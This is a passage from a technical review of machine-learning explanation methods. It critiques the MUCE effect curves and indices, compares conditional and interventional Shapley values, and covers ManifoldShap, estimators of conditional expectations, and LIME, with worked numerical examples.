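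The indices for TP3 also show that the features interact. When F1 is the feature of interest, the gap averages 0.62 on the increasing side and 0.01 on the decreasing side. For F2, it averages 0.02 on the increasing side and 0.60 on the decreasing side. Both results fit a drop that occurs only when F1 is higher and F2 is lower.

A two-feature ICE surface would also have shown this drop, since the data set has only two features. A search is more useful when a data set has many features, because there are too many combinations to plot. In the published examples with more than two features, however, changing one feature was enough to change the predicted class.

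### When the search gets stuck

The TP3 plot with F2 as the feature of interest contains an obvious error. Part of the maximum curve lies below the ICE curve, close to the minimum curve. The true maximum cannot be lower than the ICE curve, because the ICE curve shows the prediction with the other features unchanged, and the search can leave them unchanged.

Ruiz-España and colleagues attribute the error to the greedy search and to ties between candidates. Ties are common in tree-based models because the output is constant within a region, as Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. For TP3, small changes in F1 alone barely change the prediction, so the search may move to a higher F1 that seems equally good. When F2 then changes, the prediction at this F1 may be much lower, and a single step back may not be enough to recover.

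The error also lowers the index. The uncertainty+ for F2 is only 0.02 partly because the maximum curve has fallen to the level of the minimum, so the low value is weak evidence that little can change when F2 increases. A simple improvement would be to include the unchanged case among the candidates at every position, which would keep the maximum curve from ever falling below the ICE curve. This would not correct a search that gets stuck above the ICE curve, and the plot would not show that error.

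A more basic weakness is that each candidate changes only one of the other features. If the prediction drops only when two of them change together, no single step lowers it and the search stops. For example, a model with three features might predict 0.1 if all three are above 0.05 and 0.9 otherwise. The case is (0, 0, 0), each step is 0.1, and x1 is the feature of interest.

| Point (x1, x2, x3) | Prediction | Does the search test it? |
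|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.9 | Yes, as the starting point |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.9 | Yes |
| (0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.9 | Yes |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | No |

After x1 moves to 0.1, the search tries changing x2 alone and then x3 alone. The prediction stays at 0.9 both times, so the search keeps neither change. The same happens at every later position, and when x2 or x3 is the feature of interest. All three features therefore have a stability of 1.00 and an uncertainty of 0, although moving all three by one step would reduce the prediction from 0.9 to 0.1. Software that accepts ties can find the drop only if it happens to choose the right tied candidates.

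TP3 was an easier case because only one other feature had to change. MUCE can find a joint effect of two features if one of them is the feature of interest and the other can cross its threshold in one step. It can also find effects of three or more features if the prediction improves a little with each step. Cases are difficult when the prediction does not improve until several of the other features have changed.

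A step can also skip over a narrow change in the prediction. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, study glitches, in which a prediction changes abruptly and then changes back as one feature increases slightly. In their example, a model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They found glitches in almost every tree-based model they examined. In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and then rose again within a tiny range of a measure of cell shape. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

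The stored ICE grid has the same problem. A grid of 101 points over a feature's full range has only about 10 points within the stability range, so a glitch between two of them would leave the stability at 1.00.

### Guaranteed bounds for tree models

All the tests of MUCE used tree-based models, for which other methods can give guaranteed limits on the prediction. Those other methods use the trees' thresholds and output values, so they don't work for an arbitrary black box.

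*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes a method that visits each leaf (an end point of a tree, with one output value) only once. For a small neighbourhood, it would find the lowest and highest leaf values that the neighbourhood reaches in each tree, then add up the lowest values and the highest values separately. The model's output within the neighbourhood can't lie outside these two totals. The limits remain valid for a classifier that converts the total into a probability, because a higher total always means a higher probability.

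These limits can be too wide because different trees may reach their lowest values at different inputs. Suppose one tree returns 0 when x is negative and 1 otherwise, while another returns 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Their sum is always 1, but the method gives limits of 0 and 2.

This conflict does not arise for a single tree. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest input change that alters the tree's decision, in time proportional to the size of the tree. The three-feature model above is a tree with three splits. One of its leaves has the value 0.1 and covers inputs near the case, so checking the leaves finds the drop that MUCE misses.

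For many trees together, the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, built a search called VERITAS that can stop at any time and still give useful limits. It chooses one leaf from each tree in turn and keeps only combinations that some input can reach. For the trees it has not yet processed, it assumes the highest leaf still compatible with its choices, which gives an upper limit on the model's highest output. Complete combinations give a lower limit and an input that reaches it. The two limits move closer together as the search continues.

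Each point on MUCE's maximum curve is a prediction that the model makes, so the curve gives a lower limit on the true maximum but does not show how much higher it could be. VERITAS gives both a lower and an upper limit, and the distance between them shows how much remains unknown. An analyst with an XGBoost model could use VERITAS to check the MUCE curves, and Ruiz-España and colleagues could have used it to measure how often their search fails.

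Both approaches explain only one neighbourhood at a time. Naik and colleagues examine a tree-based model across its whole input space. They count the regions in which changing only chosen features, such as race or age, can alter the output by more than a set amount. A MUCE plot for one applicant cannot show how common such changes are among other applicants.

### What the indices say about each feature

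Ruiz-España and colleagues present the indices as a way to compare features without inspecting many plots. Stability works reasonably well for this purpose, but uncertainty does not. In the housing example, five of the seven features have an uncertainty of 0.87, including the average number of bedrooms, which has no visible effect on the prediction by itself.

This is probably because the search changes the income group while it examines the other features. Income has the largest separate effect in this case, with a stability of 0.35, so changing it alone can move the prediction by 0.65. For any other feature of interest, the search can change income to make the prediction very high or very low. It cannot do this when examining income itself, so the most influential feature has the lowest uncertainty, at only 0.23.

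TP4 shows the same pattern more clearly. F2 alone can change the prediction by 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, which is the uncertainty of both F1 and F3, while F2 has an uncertainty of 0.00. Ruiz-España and colleagues correctly conclude that changing the prediction requires changing F2. But the 0.47 describes the neighbourhood of the case and gives no information about F1 or F3. It would be clearer to report one spread for the whole neighbourhood and a stability value for each feature.

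The housing neighbourhood is also much larger than the 5% range suggests, because the experiments allowed the income group and the quadrant to take any of their values. The search could move a district from the lowest of the five income groups to the highest. An uncertainty of 0.87 therefore does not mean that small changes in the inputs could reverse the prediction.

The suggested feature changes need similar care. Ruiz-España and colleagues propose using the points with the highest and lowest predictions as counterfactuals, which are altered cases that would receive a different prediction. For TP4, all three searches raised F2 by 0.20 to reach the lowest prediction. The search with F2 as the feature of interest also raised F3 by 0.38, while the search for F3 left F3 unchanged. The change in F3 is evidently unnecessary, but a reader who saw only the F2 search could think it was required.

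TP4 also shows that the indices do not measure correctness. Its values are (0.37, −0.97, 0.02). If the ellipsoid is centred on the origin, the case lies just inside it, since 0.37²/9 + 0.97² + 0.02² = 0.96 < 1. The correct class would then be negative, but the model predicts a positive with a probability of about 0.7. Raising F2 by 0.20 lowers the probability to about 0.2, which is on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold. The indices show that the prediction is sensitive to F2, but not that the original prediction is wrong.

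### A discrepancy in the published numbers

For TP3, the overall uncertainty of 0.38 does not agree with the two halves. In the published formulas, uncertainty+ and uncertainty− both include the central gap D_0, while the overall index includes it once. Adding the halves and correcting for this gives

uncertainty = (uncertainty+ + uncertainty−) / 2 − D_0 / N.

The published overall uncertainty of 0.38 is too high for both F1 and F2. For F1, the average of 0.62 and 0.01 is 0.315. The central gap cannot be negative if the maximum curve starts at or above the minimum curve, so the overall uncertainty should be at most 0.315, or 0.32 allowing for rounding. The same calculation for F2 gives at most 0.31.

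A possible explanation is that the software divides each sum by its number of gaps, whereas the formulas divide by N even though the overall sum has N + 1 terms. With five positions, each half would average three gaps. The overall uncertainty for F1 would then be (3 × 0.62 + 3 × 0.01 − D_0) / 5, which is about 0.38 if the central gap is close to zero. The value for F2 would be about 0.37, or possibly 0.38 after allowing for rounding.

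The housing results also fit this explanation. If the gap is 0.87 at every position, true averages give 0.87 for all the indices. The published formulas would give a higher value for each half than for the whole unless N was large. Ruiz-España and colleagues don't report N, so readers can't tell from the paper whether this explanation is right.

### Unrealistic inputs and missing comparisons

Ruiz-España and colleagues acknowledge that their method can create unrealistic cases, especially when features are correlated. The small stability range limits this problem but does not remove it. For the case (1, 0.5) in the test models, the most unusual corner of the range is (1.3, 0.2), where x2 is only 1.4 standard deviations below its typical value for that x1. If the correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.8, even the range around a typical case such as (1, 1) would have a corner at (1.3, 0.7), where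 x2 is more than four standard deviations below its typical value.

The search makes this worse because it looks for the most extreme predictions, and a flexible model may produce them where no data constrain it. A range can also extend beyond the observed values of a single feature. The housing case has a median house age of 51 years, so a 5% range rounded to whole years would reach 53, but no block group in the filtered data is above 52.

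The indices also assume predictions between 0 and 1. For a model that predicts house prices in dollars, one minus the change in the prediction would be a large negative number. An analyst could divide the change by the range of possible predictions, but Ruiz-España and colleagues point out that this range is often unknown in advance. They list regression and survival analysis as needing an adapted version. The method applies only to tabular data and would need extensions for images, sound or text.

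The paper does not compare MUCE with established local methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, or SHAP, which calculates Shapley values. Ruiz-España and colleagues suggest that MUCE could complement these methods by showing how stable the important features are, but they leave the comparison to future work. The evaluation covers five synthetic cases and one detailed housing case. It does not include a user study or measure how close the search comes to the true extremes.

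As of 9 February 2026, the public record of the paper by Ruiz-España and colleagues listed one version, dated 12 January, and no code. No later version or independent test seems to have appeared since. Without the original software, other researchers would have to choose the number of iterations and the rule for ties themselves, and both choices can change the curves.

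## Shapley values built from conditional expectations

The widely used method SHAP produces a feature attribution, which gives each feature one number for its share in a prediction, rather than a curve as MUCE does. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It calculates these numbers using the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants.

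To apply the rule to a prediction, imagine that all the features of a case start out hidden and that someone reveals them one at a time. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With nothing revealed, v(∅) is the average prediction E[f(X)]. With everything revealed, v equals the actual prediction f(x). Each revealed feature moves the expected prediction up or down, by an amount that depends on which features came before it. The Shapley value of feature i is its average contribution over all orders:

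φ_i = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)].

Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders R, and S_R is the set of features that come before i in the order R. Ten features have 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 sets, so software usually sums over the sets instead and weights each one by the number of orders in which exactly those features come before i.

In any single order, the steps lead from v(∅) to f(x), so they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The same is true of their averages:

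φ_1 + … + φ_M = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Shapley proved that only this formula has the sum property together with three others: participants who contribute equally get equal shares, a participant who contributes nothing gets zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of projects are the weighted sums of the separate shares. Advocates of SHAP often cite this proof. But the proof takes v as given and doesn't specify how to calculate it from a model. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* lists several methods from the literature and argues that their results differ so much that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning.

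### Two ways to average over hidden features

A model needs a value for every feature, so v(S) has to average over possible values of the hidden ones. If x_S stands for the case's revealed values and X_H for the hidden features, the two main choices are

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H) | X_S = x_S],

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H)].

The conditional version averages over cases that share the revealed values, while the interventional version averages over all cases. When S contains one feature, the conditional v(S) is a point on the M plot and the interventional v(S) is a point on the partial dependence curve.

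Many papers call the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold" and the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold". The data manifold is the part of the feature space where real cases lie.

SHAP has mixed the conditional and interventional versions. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out that Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation but, because that is hard to compute, approximated it by assuming independent features, which gives the interventional version. Some researchers then tried to improve the approximation, while Janzing and colleagues argued that it was already the right quantity.

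### Both versions for the case (1, 0.5)

With two features there are only two orders, so

φ1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})],

φ2 = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})].

In the unused-feature model, f = x1, the average prediction is 0 and the actual prediction is 1. Knowing x1 = 1 fixes the prediction at 1 in both versions, so v({1}) = 1. The versions differ when only x2 = 0.5 is known. The interventional version averages x1 over all cases, which gives 0. The conditional version averages x1 over cases with x2 = 0.5, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

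In the product model, f = x1·x2, the average prediction is 0.8 and the actual prediction is 0.5. When only x1 = 1 is known, the interventional version gives 1 × E[x2] = 0 and the conditional version gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. When only x2 = 0.5 is known, the interventional version gives 0.5 × E[x1] = 0 and the conditional version gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

| Model and version | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) |
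|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused-feature model, interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unused-feature model, conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Product model, interventional | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Product model, conditional | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Putting these values into the formulas gives the following results.

| Model and version | φ1 | φ2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused-feature model, interventional | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | 1 |
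| Unused-feature model, conditional | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.4) = 0.8 | ½(0.4 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2 | 1 |
| Product model, interventional | ½(0 − 0.8) + ½(0.5 − 0) = −0.15 | ½(0 − 0.8) + ½(0.5 − 0) = −0.15 | −0.3 |
| Product model, conditional | ½(0.8 − 0.8) + ½(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 | ½(0.2 − 0.8) + ½(0.5 − 0.8) = −0.45 | −0.3 |

In both versions, the Shapley values sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, but the versions divide that difference differently among the features. In the product model, x1's value is positive in one version and negative in the other.

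The conditional result for the product model is fairly intuitive. The average prediction for cases with x1 = 1 is 0.8, the same as the average over all cases, so learning x1 first doesn't change the expected prediction. This case's x2 is lower than usual for its x1, which lowers the prediction to 0.5, so x2 gets a negative attribution.

The interventional result is harder to interpret. The partial dependence on x1 is zero everywhere, so revealing x1 first lowers v from 0.8 to 0, whatever the value of x1. This drop occurs because the interventional approach breaks the correlation.

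### Credit for unused features

The main objection to the conditional version is that it can credit a feature the model ignores, as it did when it gave x2 a share of 0.2. Janzing and colleagues make the point with the same function, f = x1, and two binary features that are always equal. When both are 1, the prediction exceeds its average by ½, and the conditional version gives each feature ¼. They argue that a feature should get an attribution of zero if f does not depend on it.

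They distinguish a person's real attribute from the number entered into the model for it. Changing the number entered for one feature doesn't change the other entries, so the hidden entries should keep their usual distribution. This is an intervention on the inputs of a computer program, and it requires no assumptions about cause and effect outside the computer. The hidden features stay correlated with each other, because the intervention breaks only their link with the revealed ones.

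Unused features also receive credit in real data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients, that uses only three of ten features. The conditional Shapley values of the other seven were not zero. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the shares of the other features shrank.

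Conditional Shapley values therefore depend on which columns are in the table. If an analyst explains the unused-feature model with x1 as the only feature, x1 gets a Shapley value of 1. Adding the column x2 reduces that value to 0.8, although every prediction stays the same.

A feature's conditional Shapley value can also decrease when an increase in the feature raises the prediction. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the example f = 100x + y with three equally likely cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the prediction, but the conditional Shapley value of y falls from about 16.1 for the case (1, 0) to −7.9 for the case (1, 1). In these data y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so a low y indicates a high prediction.

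Whether indirect credit is a fault depends on what counts as influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and describes researchers on both sides. If a lender removes sex from its model but keeps features closely related to it, someone checking for discrimination may want sex to receive credit. Chen and colleagues mention this use, but add that a simple correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for sex.

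### Predictions at unrealistic inputs

Like partial dependence, the interventional version relies on extrapolation when features are correlated. When it reveals x1 = 1 in the test models, 37% of the x2 values it draws lie more than two standard deviations from the typical x2 for that x1.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland warn that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extend Kernel SHAP, the standard approximation for models with many features, to dependent features. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues recommend against the interventional version.

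In one experiment with a known answer, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In normal cases, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual cases, identified every outlier correctly. They counted an explanation as wrong if the first five features did not have the five largest Shapley values. Interventional explanations were wrong a quarter of the time when there was very little noise and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional version made more errors because mixing features from different cases creates new outliers, and the average in v(S) then includes the model's outputs for them.

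A second experiment shows how the interventional version can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the recorded sex changes. The new network had the same accuracy and made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional Shapley value of sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

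A Shapley value of zero for sex is correct in the narrow sense that changing only that entry no longer affects the new network's output. It is little use to an auditor who wants to know whether men and women still receive different predictions, which they do. However, the auditor cannot use conditional Shapley values to determine which of the two networks uses sex directly, because these values are identical for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs.

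Deliberate manipulation is a more serious danger. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes work by Slack and colleagues on models that, on realistic inputs, rely only on a sensitive feature such as race. Changing such a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs reduced the interventional attribution of race to zero.

Some of the accuracy comparisons in this dispute are weaker evidence than they seem, because each assumes the definition its researchers prefer. Aas and colleagues report better approximations to the "true" Shapley values, by which they mean the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues measure errors in linear models against the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the interventional value for such models. The outlier experiment is better evidence because its correct answer does not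 come from either definition, although it was designed so that the broken correlations are the whole explanation.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the analyst's goal. They recommend the interventional version, which they call "true to the model", for explaining a particular model, and the conditional version, which they call "true to the data", for using the model to learn about the world.

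Their example for the model is a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their means. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result follows almost directly from the definition. The model is linear on the log-odds scale, so a feature's interventional value is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is its coefficient and μ_i its mean. That is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its mean, so no other ranking could do better on this test.

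Their example of explaining the data uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of these genes plus noise, so they knew which genes were relevant. They then predicted the response with a lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values.

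However, an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, did about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

The proposal works well for the unused-feature model. The interventional result (1, 0) correctly shows that f responds only to x1. The conditional result (0.8, 0.2) also reflects the information x2 provides about the prediction when x1 is unknown.

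It works less well for the product model. Both interventional values are ½·x1·x2 − 0.4, where 0.4 is half the correlation. With uncorrelated features, the same function would give two values of 0.25 for the case (1, 0.5) instead of −0.15. The values therefore depend on the data as well as the model, even though they are meant to be true to the model.

The sign also depends on whether the hidden features are drawn together or separately when averaging. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows, with a product of two binary features, that drawing them separately changes the average prediction from which the attributions start. In the product model, separate draws give v(∅) = 0 instead of 0.8, and the values again become 0.25 each. Janzing and colleagues draw the hidden features together, as in the calculation above. Chen and colleagues tested only models that were linear on the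 scale they explained, where this choice makes no difference.

Conditional Shapley values are also true to the data only if the model is accurate; otherwise, they describe only its predictions. Frye and colleagues prove that if the model predicts the true probability of each outcome, the conditional v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S. The Shapley values then measure how informative each feature is about the outcome. They checked this with a random forest that uses ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs to predict whether a person has used LSD. When they retrained the forest on each of the 1,024 sets of features and divided the accuracy among the features, the result was almost the same as the conditional values of the original forest.

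Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of v(S) as often the most consequential one in this kind of attribution, and recommends the interventional version for debugging and the conditional version for measuring predictive importance. This is close to the position of Chen and colleagues. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial and calculates both versions for its fairness test on four prediction tasks from US census data. It also mistakenly lists Aas and colleagues as supporters of the interventional version, when they support the conditional one.

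Reporting both versions is sensible because the difference between them shows how much credit the correlation moves between features. In the unused-feature model, it moves 0.2 from x1 to x2. In the product model, it moves 0.3 from x2 to x1. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) similarly proposes a decomposition that combines the two versions.

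*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* rejects both versions as measures of a feature's importance over a whole data set. It requires a measure to give unused features zero importance and to avoid extrapolation, but not that the importances add up to a total. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The variance of the predictions is then only 0.2, so splitting it equally would give each feature an importance of 0.1, even though each directly affects every prediction. The proposed measure, which accumulates local effects along many paths through the data, gives each feature an importance of 1. It does not explain single predictions, so it does not replace SHAP for that purpose.

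### Restricting interventions to realistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws the hidden features from their marginal distribution, as the interventional version does, but keeps only the combinations that fall inside a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H) | (x_S, X_H) lies in Z].

Here the probability in the condition comes from the marginal distribution of X_H. In practice, an analyst trains a classifier g that returns about 1 for realistic inputs and about 0 for others, and then calculates

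v(S) ≈ E[f(x_S, X_H)·g(x_S, X_H)] / E[g(x_S, X_H)].

Changing the model outside Z cannot affect the result, which protects against the manipulation Slack and colleagues demonstrated, provided the classifier is good.

For the two test models, Z can be the ellipse that contains the most typical 95% of cases. When x2 = 0.5, the ellipse limits x1 to values between −1.04 and 1.84. Averaging x1 over its marginal distribution within these limits gives 0.19, which lies between the interventional value of 0 and the conditional value of 0.4. The same calculation for the other sets gives the results in the middle row.

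| Version | Unused-feature model (φ1, φ2) | Product model (φ1, φ2) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (1, 0) | (−0.15, −0.15) |
| ManifoldShap, 95% region | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.09, −0.26) |
| Conditional | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.15, −0.45) |

The compromise still gives credit to the unused feature, because knowing x2 limits which values of x1 are realistic. The credit depends on the size of the region, and falls from 0.10 to 0.06 if Z contains 99% of cases. In the product model the two values add up to −0.17 instead of −0.3, because the average prediction inside the region is 0.67. Taufiq and colleagues present their method as much less sensitive to correlation than the conditional version, and these numbers are consistent with that. But the analyst has to choose the region, and no size is obviously correct.

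They also criticise an earlier attempt by Yeh and colleagues, which multiplies each prediction by the density of the data at that point. This explains the product of the model and the density, which can be very different from the model itself. For example, if f = exp(x1²/2) and the features are independent standard normals, x1 cancels out of the product and gets a value of zero, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

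### Estimating the conditional expectations

The test models have known conditional distributions, but an analyst with real data must estimate them for every set of revealed features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* sorts the estimation methods into six classes. Estimating v({2}) in the unused-feature model, where the correct value is 0.4, shows how they differ.

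Four of the classes use Monte Carlo integration. They generate K versions of the hidden features, combine each with the revealed values, and average the model's predictions:

v(S) ≈ [f(x_S, h_1) + … + f(x_S, h_K)] / K.

The independence method, also called the interventional version, draws h_1 to h_K from all training cases. It gives a value near 0.

The empirical method gives more weight to training cases whose revealed features resemble those of the case being explained. In the example, it averages x1 over cases whose x2 is close to 0.5. It is hard to decide how close they have to be. If only exact matches count and every value is unique, the case matches only itself. Then v({2}) = 1, and both features get 0.5. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows that all features then get the same number with any model. Accepting more distant cases avoids this but weakens the dependence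 between features that the method is meant to preserve. With many revealed features, even loose matches become rare.

Parametric methods assume a family of distributions. If the features are jointly normal, the hidden ones have the conditional mean

μ_H + Σ_HS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S),

where μ contains the means and Σ the covariances of the features. For the example this is 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The formula is exact if the assumption is correct, but real features are often skewed or categorical.

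Generative methods learn the distribution from the data. Frye and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses a row into a few numbers and a decoder turns them back into a row. They add a second encoder that receives only the revealed features and learns to produce similar numbers, from which the decoder can generate plausible complete rows. Because the generator does not depend on f, it can be reused for every model trained on the same data.

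The two remaining classes use regression. Because a conditional expectation minimises squared error, an analyst can estimate v(S) by training another model to predict f(X) from the revealed features. In the example, a regression of x1 on x2 gives the line 0.8·x2, which is 0.4 at x2 = 0.5. Separate regression fits a new model for each set of features, so ten features require 1,022 models. Surrogate regression trains one model for all the sets and marks the hidden features with a special value called a mask.

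The neural network that Richman and Wüthrich use for their M plots is a surrogate of this kind. To train the network, written NN, they make three copies of the n training rows and minimise

loss = (1/3n) Σ_l [t_l − NN(z_l)]²,

where z_l is a row in one of the copies and t_l is its target:

1. The first copy has no hidden features, and the target is the prediction f(x). This teaches the network the case where everything is known.
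2. In the second copy every feature is hidden, and the target is the average prediction.
3. In the third copy each feature is hidden with probability ½, independently of the others, and the target is still f(x).

The third copy trains the model to estimate most of the conditional expectations. When x1 is hidden and x2 = 0.5, the rows have many different targets, and the output that minimises the squared error is their average. The other two copies are necessary because random masking rarely hides every feature or none. With ten features, it leaves only about one row in 1,024 complete.

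The mask also has to be chosen carefully, because a real case could have the same values and the network could not tell it apart from a row with everything hidden. Richman and Wüthrich therefore use an observed case whose prediction is within 0.1% of the average, so that the real case and the hidden row have nearly the same target. Among such cases, they choose the one closest to the centre of the data. They found that a mask far from the centre made training harder. If f is a neural network of the same design, the surrogate can start from f's weights.

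Frye and colleagues also trained a surrogate and compared it with their generative method. The table gives the mean squared difference between the full prediction and the estimate of v(S); lower values are better.

| Data | Independence | Generative | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone age | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
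| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error cannot reach zero, because a subset of the features does not fully determine the prediction. For the drug data, where the exact conditional averages are available, the lowest possible error is 0.0436, so the surrogate was almost perfect. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative method, but it has to be retrained for each new model. Taufiq and colleagues object that training a surrogate is harder than training the original model, because the surrogate has to handle every set of hidden features.

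Software labels don't reliably show whether a program calculates conditional or interventional Shapley values. On the drug data, Frye and colleagues tested Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, using a setting that follows the paths of the trees instead of drawing from background data. The results roughly matched the interventional values, not the conditional ones.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* tests all six classes in simulations where the true values are known. The simulations start with a simple, interpretable model as a check, then move to more complex ones, with varying strengths of dependence and numbers of training cases. The study also applies the methods to real data sets and records how long they take.

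It recommends parametric methods when the analyst can specify the distribution almost correctly, since these generally gave the most accurate Shapley values. When the distribution is unknown, as it is for most real data, it recommends either a generative method or a regression model similar in form to the model being explained. Regression methods often take longer to train than Monte Carlo methods take to set up, but they then explain each prediction faster. A bank that explains thousands of decisions a day therefore has more reason to train a regression than a researcher with ten cases does.

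The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so they can't be used to check the choice of estimator. But the squared error in the table above can be computed for any data set, so an analyst can compare several estimators on cases left out of training and keep the one with the lowest error.

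## Effect curves compared with feature attributions

Even a perfectly estimated Shapley value measures something different from an effect curve. A feature attribution divides the difference between one prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction, among the features. An effect curve shows what the model would predict if a feature had a different value.

In the heart disease model of Padmanabhan and colleagues, one patient's Shapley values add up to −0.19, so the predicted risk is 19 percentage points below the average. Chest pain type contributes −0.15 and the slope of the electrocardiogram segment +0.14. Neither number shows how the predicted risk would change if the patient had another type of chest pain. An ICE plot would show that, but not how much of the 19-point difference to attribute to chest pain type.

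LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, gives a third kind of answer, a slope for each feature. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, describe the usual version, which works as follows:

1. Create many altered copies of the case by adding random noise to its features.
2. Record the model's prediction for each copy.
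3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the case.
4. Fit a linear function to the weighted predictions and report its coefficients.

If z_k is copy k and w_k its weight, the fit minimises

Σ_k w_k [f(z_k) − b₀ − b₁z_k1 − … − b_M z_kM]²,

usually with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. In the product model, f = x1·x2, a copy of the case (1, 0.5) has the form (1 + d1, 0.5 + d2), and its prediction is

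0.5 + 0.5·d1 + d2 + d1·d2.

If the noise is symmetric and independent for the two features, the last term is uncorrelated with d1 and d2. Without the penalty, the linear fit therefore has slopes of 0.5 and 1, matching those of the two ICE curves, and leaves out the interaction. For more complex models, the slopes also depend on the spread of the noise.

LIME's values need not sum to any particular quantity. In this case, multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from its mean gives 0.5 for each feature. The total is 1, although the prediction is 0.3 below the average.

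### A negative value on a rising curve

The interventional Shapley value of x1 for the case (1, 0.5) is −0.15, although raising x1 raises the prediction with a slope of 0.5. Both numbers are correct because they are based on different comparisons. The prediction of 0.5 is 0.3 below the average of 0.8, and the Shapley formula assigns half of this shortfall to each feature. The slope compares the case with one that has a higher x1 and the same x2, so it does not depend on the average prediction.

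In the product model, the interventional value of x1 is ½·x1·x2 − 0.4. The table compares this value with the change in the prediction when x1 increases by 1.

| Case (x1, x2) | Prediction | Shapley value of x1 | Change when x1 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.5 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.10 | +0.5 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| (−1, −1.5) | 1.5 | 0.35 | −1.5 |

In the third case, x1 has a Shapley value of zero although the prediction is sensitive to x1. In the last case, its Shapley value is positive, but raising x1 lowers the prediction.

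The sign of the Shapley value matches the direction of the effect in exactly half of the population. Each case (x1, x2) is as common as its opposite (−x1, −x2). Both have the same prediction and the same Shapley value, but their ICE curves for x1 slope in opposite directions. The argument also applies to conditional Shapley values.

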